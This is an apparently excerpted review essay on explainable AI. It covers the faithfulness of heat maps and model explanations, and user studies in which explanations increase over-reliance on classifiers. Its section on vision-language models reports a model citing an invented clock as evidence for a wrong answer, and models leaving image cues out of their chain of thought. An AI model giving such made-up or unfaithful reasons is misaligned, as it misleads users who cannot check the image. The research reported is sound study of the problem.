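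The image result covers only questions about single pixels. The biologist is asking about a whole patch of snow, a question that may be easier to answer. The theorem also applies to groups of features, but not to Grad-CAM.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first and then running the model on altered inputs. If its output can't change by more than *L* times the change in a feature, *n* random trials will detect an effect of size ε within a range δ with a sensitivity of at least

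$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five trials on one pixel give 92%. For ten pixels that may matter only in combination, the researchers put the number at roughly 20,000. A developer who suspects the snow can do better by replacing all of it with grass and running the classifier once, because she has a specific change in mind.

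### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should stop relying on post-hoc explanations where much is at stake. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A post-hoc explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original.
2. So any simpler explanation is wrong about the model for some inputs.
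3. People who can't tell for which inputs it is wrong can't fully trust the explanation, or the model on the strength of it.
4. In high-stakes decisions, even one mistake may be too many.
5. Developers can usually build a readable model that is about as accurate.
6. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also contrasts high and low stakes. It notes that the field developed on tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single error does little harm, and criticizes most developers for not even trying to build a readable model.

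The argument is strongest for the credit applicant. The inputs have names, and if a short formula predicts repayment as well as a large network, the bank has little reason to use the network and then approximate it. The argument depends on the fifth premise, which a bank can check by building both models.

Images are much harder, because even a formula with twenty weights isn't readable if the weights belong to twenty pixels. Rudin accepts that using few pixels doesn't make an image model readable, and points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. But Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (*This Looks Like That... Does it?*, 2021) showed that specially made noise, and even the traces left by JPEG compression, could mislead the comparisons in ProtoPNet. The readable part of such a model still takes its input from an ordinary network, as it does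 in a concept bottleneck.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing like any other. Their second paper on the subject, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), shows how such a claim can be true and still mislead. It examines text classifiers with two parts. The first part selects some words to highlight, and the second decides from those words alone. The highlighted words are therefore all that the second part receives, but the first part can pass on its own decision through the pattern of highlighting, for instance by selecting words near the beginning for one label and near the end for another. For one such system, a separate program given only the pattern, not the words, recovered the decision on film reviews 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This doesn't prove that the second part used the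 pattern, but nothing in the design prevents it. An image classifier that first crops a region and then labels the crop could have the same fault.

Another objection is that the first two premises apply to explanations meant to substitute for the whole model, whereas an explanation of one label can be incomplete without being wrong. The statement "With grass in place of the snow, the classifier labels this picture 'husky'" is true if someone has run the classifier on the edited picture and got that label, even though it doesn't cover any other photograph. Rudin's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to approximations such as LIME's weighted sum than to tested statements of this kind.

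Jacovi and Goldberg also think it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not perfectly faithful, since every explanation leaves something out and researchers will always find a counterexample. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or groups of similar inputs. A hospital could then use a method for the kind of scan on which the method had passed its tests. Researchers have not yet agreed on such a measure.

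### Reasons that vision-language models give

When a vision-language model writes that the animal has a long muzzle, readers can easily check this against the photograph, but they can't easily check whether the muzzle influenced the model's label. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a model that wrongly answers "Noon" when asked what time of day a photograph shows, and cites a clock on a building and the shadows as evidence. Someone who can't see the picture, such as a blind user, would find this convincing. The paper proposes scoring explanations for how well they fit the image and how well they distinguish the answer from its alternatives. Such scores would expose an invented clock but, like the ratings that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used, they can't show what influenced the label.

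To test influence, researchers edit the image. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this in four steps:

1. Ask the model for an answer and an explanation.
2. Extract the visible things that the explanation mentions.
3. Have an image generator alter each of them in the picture.
4. Ask again, and score whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly.

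For the husky, the generator would shorten the muzzle. If the label were still "wolf", the muzzle was not necessary for it. On 120 questions about photographs, Ding and colleagues found "substantial faithfulness gaps" in several models. However, the label can also stay the same when the explanation is accurate. If the muzzle and the coat were each enough for "wolf", altering only one would not change the label, although both were real reasons.

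This procedure starts from what the model mentions, so it could easily miss the snow if the model left it out. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) instead introduced misleading cues, some in the text and some in the image, and checked whether the models mentioned them in their written reasoning. Even models trained specifically to reason rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image, though the models mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. Snow behind a husky is also a cue in the image. Some models reasoned correctly and then abruptly switched to another answer, which Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using as a warning sign.

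*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (September 2026) provides the most recent figures. It compares eight models on answering questions about photographs (A-OKVQA) and judging whether a photograph supports a sentence (SNLI-VE). The models gave their reasons either after the answer or before it, as a chain of thought. Higher scores mean more faithful explanations.

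| When the model gave its reasons | Questions about photographs | Judging a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer | 0.280 to 0.322 | 0.203 to 0.324 |
| Before the answer | 0.166 to 0.224 | 0.090 to 0.164 |

All eight models scored lower on both tasks when they reasoned before answering, and every difference was statistically significant. One might have expected higher scores, since reasons written before an answer can influence it. Perhaps the scores fell because a long chain of thought mentions many things whether or not they matter to the answer, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

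The scores also depend heavily on the test. For the questions about photographs, the model Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.954 and 0.932 on a simpler yes-or-no test of consistency, but 0.317 and 0.177 on the stricter test. According to the paper, the simpler test hardly distinguishes between models. A developer who reported only the simpler test's results could present the same explanations as almost perfectly faithful.

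Neither task is plain labelling, and all eight models are openly available and mostly much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The figures therefore don't show how often a leading commercial system would give the biologist the real reason for the label "wolf".

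## Whether the explanation helps the person who receives it

Suppose the biologist gets a heat map that passes every faithfulness test. It marks the snow below the dog, and the classifier did use the snow. She may still take the bright area to mean that the classifier found the animal's feet, and count the husky as a wolf. Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the classifier, so they can't show how a person will interpret the explanation. To find that out, researchers have to show people explanations and record what they say and do.

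### Liking, trusting, understanding and deciding

User studies measure several different effects, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Effect | What researchers record | What it would mean for the biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, complete or useful the explanation seems | She finds the heat map clear |
| Trust | Ratings of trust, or how often people accept the classifier's labels | She accepts "wolf" without a second look |
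| Understanding | How often people correctly predict what the classifier will say | She predicts that the next husky on snow will also get "wolf" |
| Decision quality | How often people's own final answers are right | She records the animal as a husky |

Researchers call the prediction test in the third row "forward simulation." It measures only part of understanding, since someone may predict well without being able to say why.

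An explanation can increase some of the four effects and decrease others. Once the biologist understands that snow leads the classifier to answer "wolf", she should trust that label less for winter photographs. A satisfying explanation also does not necessarily improve decisions. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred and trusted one of two interfaces even though they made worse decisions with it.

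### How more trust can mean more mistakes

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "wolf" or "husky" and gets 80 right. A biologist checks every label and changes the ones she doubts. Since there are only two labels, each change either corrects an error or introduces one. She then repeats the task on similar photographs, this time with heat maps that nearly always mark the animal's face.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
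|---|---|---|
| Right labels she keeps, out of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong labels she corrects, out of 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Labels she accepts in total | 84 | 94 |
| Photographs with the right label at the end | 88 | 84 |

The heat maps lead her to accept ten more labels. Three of those are right, and without the maps she would have changed them to wrong ones. The other seven are wrong, and she would have corrected them. Accepting a wrong label because the classifier gave it is called over-reliance, and here it causes more errors than the extra trust prevents.

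Whether extra trust pays depends on how often the classifier is right. Let *a* be the share of right labels, *u* the rise in the share of right labels she accepts, and *v* the rise in the share of wrong labels she accepts. The change in final accuracy is

$$a\,u - (1-a)\,v$$

In the example, *u* is 3/80 and *v* is 7/20, so the change is 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04. If the classifier had been right for 95 of 100 photographs and the heat maps had affected her in the same way, accuracy would have risen by about 1.8 points.

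A study can therefore make an explanation look good by including few wrong labels. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because, as the paper acknowledges, its advice was always correct. Anything that made people follow that advice more often would have raised their accuracy.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also got a heat map, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that raise the label's score most. A fourth group got a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching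 object and doesn't use the classifier. The last group got the three training images with the same label that were most similar to the photograph according to the network.

Each person judged 30 photographs, either of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet or only of dog breeds. The researchers chose the photographs so that two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of the wrong labels came from adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network.

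| What people saw besides the confidence score | Right judgements, ImageNet | Right judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM, while the three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone.

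Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how well people would do on ordinary photographs, where most labels are right. For ImageNet, a program that accepted labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People with only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those with a heat map reached up to 88.8%. But the map that ignored the classifier brought a similar gain, so people evidently didn't need information about the classifier to benefit. The maps may have helped by drawing attention to the object, or by making people look more carefully.

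For dog breeds, the order changed, and people with similar images did best, at 82.9%. The program alone got 81.1%, and people with the confidence score or a heat map did worse than the program. Showing similar images therefore helped when most labels were right but hurt when two in three were wrong. This fits the arithmetic above, because Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations generally made people accept more labels. On the altered dog photographs, where every label was wrong, the similar images often showed a breed almost identical to the real one, and people accepted the wrong label.

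The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning experts. Those shown similar images were right 76.7% of the time and those shown Grad-CAM 68.0%, but one group had only six people and the other five. The main study was much larger, but it ran online, and the researchers couldn't control how much participants already knew about dogs.

### Birds, and the explanations people prefer

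*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with the prototypes that some networks match against a new photograph. Its 19 studies had 50 online participants each. They covered two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, and ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

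In one task, people saw a single explanation and said whether they thought the classifier was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and tried to pick the correct label, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the birds to stop people from relying on their own knowledge.

| Photographs of birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
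|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong labels that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct label when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct label when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

People believed more than half of the wrong labels with every explanation method, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. However, no group judged the birds without explanations, because a photograph with a hidden label would have given them nothing to judge. The figures show that the explanations failed to warn people, but not how much of the belief the explanations caused.

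The Grad-CAM groups were also asked which of the four labels the classifier had chosen, a task close to forward simulation. When the classifier was wrong, they named its choice 53.6% of the time but the correct label only 26.4%. They could partly tell what the classifier had answered, but this didn't help them see that the answer was wrong.

Participants rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after seeing their results. They also said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. In the studies where people had to pick the correct label, they had often picked the wrong one even with these explanations.

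*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas and hid the similarity values that the networks use. The prototype columns may therefore understate what those networks could offer. However, Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the full explanations overwhelmed people in early trials, which suggests that the full versions would have been of limited use.

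*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sounds. The interviewers showed them three real results from the app, two of them wrong, with invented explanations in four forms. Fourteen people named prototypes among their favourites, because prototypes compare parts of the bird as birdwatchers do. Many found the heat maps too coarse to be informative. One asked about the highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

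These findings are about satisfaction, and nobody in the interviews had to detect a mistake. When Kim and colleagues tested whether people could detect mistakes, prototypes did better than heat maps on one measure and worse on another. One birdwatcher warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to someone still learning, who would remember the wrong bird.

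### Doctors who saw biased predictions

Sarah Jabbour and other researchers at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test of over-reliance among clinicians, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in real cases of respiratory failure. They judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions, three of them from a deliberately biased model (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). One biased model, for example, gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

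| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy compared with working alone (73%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | about −9 points |

The last row is derived from a figure in the trade publication Healthcare Dive, which reports that heat maps recovered 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But the problem was visible in the heat maps. For the model that relied on age, they marked bones, whose density falls with age, and left the lungs mostly unmarked.

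To use this explanation, a clinician had to notice that the marks lay on bone, realise that the model might be estimating age from it, conclude that the pneumonia score was worthless for this patient, and then return to her own judgement. The students who looked at the husky and wolf classifier's explanations needed only to recognise snow. Jabbour says that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating, which suggests that the later steps were the hard ones.

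The study used written cases, and each clinician saw only three biased predictions. In a hospital, colleagues might discuss the program after a month of odd pneumonia scores. They might also get used to it and check its predictions less.

### Melanomas and brain scans

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, the explanations increased the trust and confidence of the 116 clinicians who took part. Greater trust and confidence don't guarantee a better diagnosis, since a doctor can become more confident in a wrong one.

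The 2025 follow-up *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* measured how well doctors diagnosed. In it, 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed explanations than with a plain classifier. The difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to roughly half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The dermatologists' eyes also stopped more often when they disagreed with the program, which the researchers interpreted as extra mental effort. It would be useful to know whether doctors keep up that effort at the end of a long clinic.

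Other medical results are mixed, and few come from strong studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found a low risk of bias in only eight (15.7%) of the studies it assessed. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a classifier's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant.

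Another study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another heat-map method. The counterfactual images scored clearly higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, so the result applies more to patients than to radiologists. In a third study, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust, but only in a survey.

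Schuff and colleagues report that Haag's recent meta-analysis of studies on explanations in decision support also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people performed. This finding does not settle whether people perform better with an explanation than with a prediction alone.

### Does a more accurate explanation produce more understanding?

Developers who improve an explanation's faithfulness score usually assume that people will then understand the classifier better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested this assumption by giving 200 people explanations of four exact levels of correctness and measuring how well they could predict the classifier's output, a task called forward simulation.

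Each participant saw a time series instead of an image. The researchers had generated a jagged curve of 200 points at random, then added either a peak, which made it "Class A", or a valley, which made it "Class B". The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the one that determined the class was hard to pick out. A coloured band marked the stretch that an AI had supposedly used, but there was no real AI. Because the researchers had set the rule themselves, they knew the correct explanation and could shift the band sideways until it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch.

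Every participant worked at a single level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one, then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap between the band and the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
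| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. But people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their predictions could not get much worse, and that alone may explain why 55% was no different.

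Of the 51 people who saw a fully correct band, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. When the band was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Even a fully correct band only showed people where to look, and they still had to work out that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Some didn't get that far, and when the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 answers, only 12 named the right pattern.

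People were poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% of participants, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although both groups performed little better than chance. Participants' ratings of their understanding correlated with their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

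### What a study without images can tell us

Baer and colleagues chose artificial curves so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. With a photograph, a person recognises the animal and can often guess the label without looking at the heat map. Using curves makes the study a cleaner test of what people learn from the explanation itself, but it limits what we can conclude about images in three ways.

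The percentages don't apply to photographs. A heat map that overlaps the right region by 70% might do less harm on a photograph, because the biologist can see where the dog ends and correct for a misplaced edge. It might also do more harm, if the misplaced part falls on the face and looks like a good reason for the label.

The study's simulated AI always gave the right answer for the right reason. In the husky case, a correct explanation reports a bad reason, and the biologist has to notice that it is bad. The paper acknowledges that the study couldn't test whether people notice bad reasons. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a 70% correct explanation is worse than none.

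Earlier work on photographs is compatible with the finding that better correctness scores don't necessarily lead to better understanding. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from heat maps and then predicted a classifier's labels. The study found no clear link between the maps' correctness scores and how well people predicted the labels. However, the maps came from different methods and also differed in how complicated they looked.

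### Feeling able to predict the classifier

The gap between feeling and performance also appears with a text classifier. In July 2026, Schuff and colleagues reported a study in which 200 people predicted how a classifier would rate the sentiment of sentences. Some saw the important words highlighted, some saw the same information as a bar chart, and some got no explanation. The researchers also made the classifier partly random for some participants.

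People felt the program was more predictable when its explanations used highlighting rather than bar charts, but the form of explanation had no significant effect on whether their predictions were right. Randomness made their predictions significantly worse, but they didn't feel any less able to make them. The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. A radiologist who can read a scan herself might make the same mistake about a tumour classifier.

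People who trusted the program more were worse at predicting what it would do. This correlation doesn't show that trust made them careless, but it is a good reason not to treat a high trust rating as evidence of understanding.

### Why the benefits are so small

One possible reason is that the explanations didn't give participants the information they needed. In most of these studies, participants had to decide whether a label was right, but a heat map shows where a classifier found support for it. Kim and colleagues' results for BagNet fit this account. BagNet chooses the label whose map has the most colour, so people only had to find the strongest of four maps. When the label was right, they did so just 50.4% of the time, because the maps for competing labels looked too much alike. In Xie and colleagues' study, students matched maps to labels far better when the maps contrasted one label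 with its rivals. This is strong support for the account, though matching a map to a label is easier than finding an error.

Too little time is a less convincing reason for the poor results. In Schuff and colleagues' study, people who took longer predicted somewhat better, but they may simply have been more interested. Participants in Kim and colleagues' studies spent between 7 and 14 minutes on average, far less than a radiologist spends learning to use a new tool. But in Baer and colleagues' practice trials, the group given fully correct explanations rose above chance by the seventh curve, while the other three groups never clearly did so in 20. Longer practice might therefore help people who receive good explanations, but it seems unlikely to make up for bad ones.

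The third candidate is that people had no way to check the explanation. This accounts best for the difference in results between everyday objects and dog breeds. A person who knows what a lorikeet looks like can compare the photograph with three lorikeets and see that the colours don't match, but someone who can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter just sees three more dogs that look the same. Baer and colleagues' participants couldn't check either, because nothing on the curve showed that the band had moved.

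Jabbour's clinicians are harder to fit into this account, since they had the X-ray, the patient's history and the knowledge to check the diagnosis. But they had no easy way to check the model's reason, because a heat map on the bones doesn't identify age as the reason. The first and third reasons seem to work together here. A sentence such as "the score would drop if the patient were 60" would have given the clinicians an answer they could act on, and they would have known at once that something was wrong. This is a prediction, since no study here tested such a sentence.

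### What a practitioner needs

A practitioner sees many labels from the same classifier and can overrule any of them. She needs to know when to do so, which makes it worth her time to learn the classifier's general weaknesses. Forward simulation, or predicting what the classifier will output, is therefore a sensible goal for her. A radiologist who can predict that the classifier will miss tumours near the edge of a scan will check there herself.

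She also needs to know how to give the classifier better images. The Merlin users asked for this before they had seen any explanations. One already chose photographs that showed the bird from the side and raised the contrast when the light was poor. Some complained that heat maps gave them nothing to act on, since highlighting the bird didn't show them how to take a better picture. Eight of the 20 wanted to see the app's confidence so they could judge when to believe it. Fourteen hoped to get better at identifying birds themselves, so a wrong but convincing explanation could lead them to misidentify birds long afterward.

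### What an affected person needs

The patient and the loan applicant usually face one decision, and they can't overrule it. They have little use for predicting the classifier's decisions about other people. They need to know whether something went wrong in their own case and what they can do next. The patient can't compare a heat map with his scan, so he also needs someone who can do that for him and an explanation in words he understands.

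Raising trust is an even worse goal for an explanation given to the patient than for one given to the radiologist. If the label "no tumour" is wrong, an explanation that reassures him may keep him from going back to the doctor while his symptoms get worse.

Research on affected people still often measures reassurance. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, 113 students played a patient with stomach trouble. The diagnosis from an imaginary program called MediBot changed from a suspected infection to irritable bowel syndrome, and finally to coeliac disease. Different groups got written reasons, reasons with pictures, reasons with examples, or no explanation. Satisfaction and trust matter for real patients, who may be harmed if they give up on treatment. But the students knew the illness was invented, so trusting the program too much could not harm them.

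A better test would copy the study designs that revealed over-reliance among practitioners. Researchers could ask volunteers to treat a refused loan application as their own, put a wrong debt figure in half of the files, and count how many people in each group dispute the decision. A useful explanation would lead more people to dispute the refusals in the faulty files without prompting needless disputes over the others. An explanation that only made both groups happier with the refusal would benefit the bank rather than the applicants.
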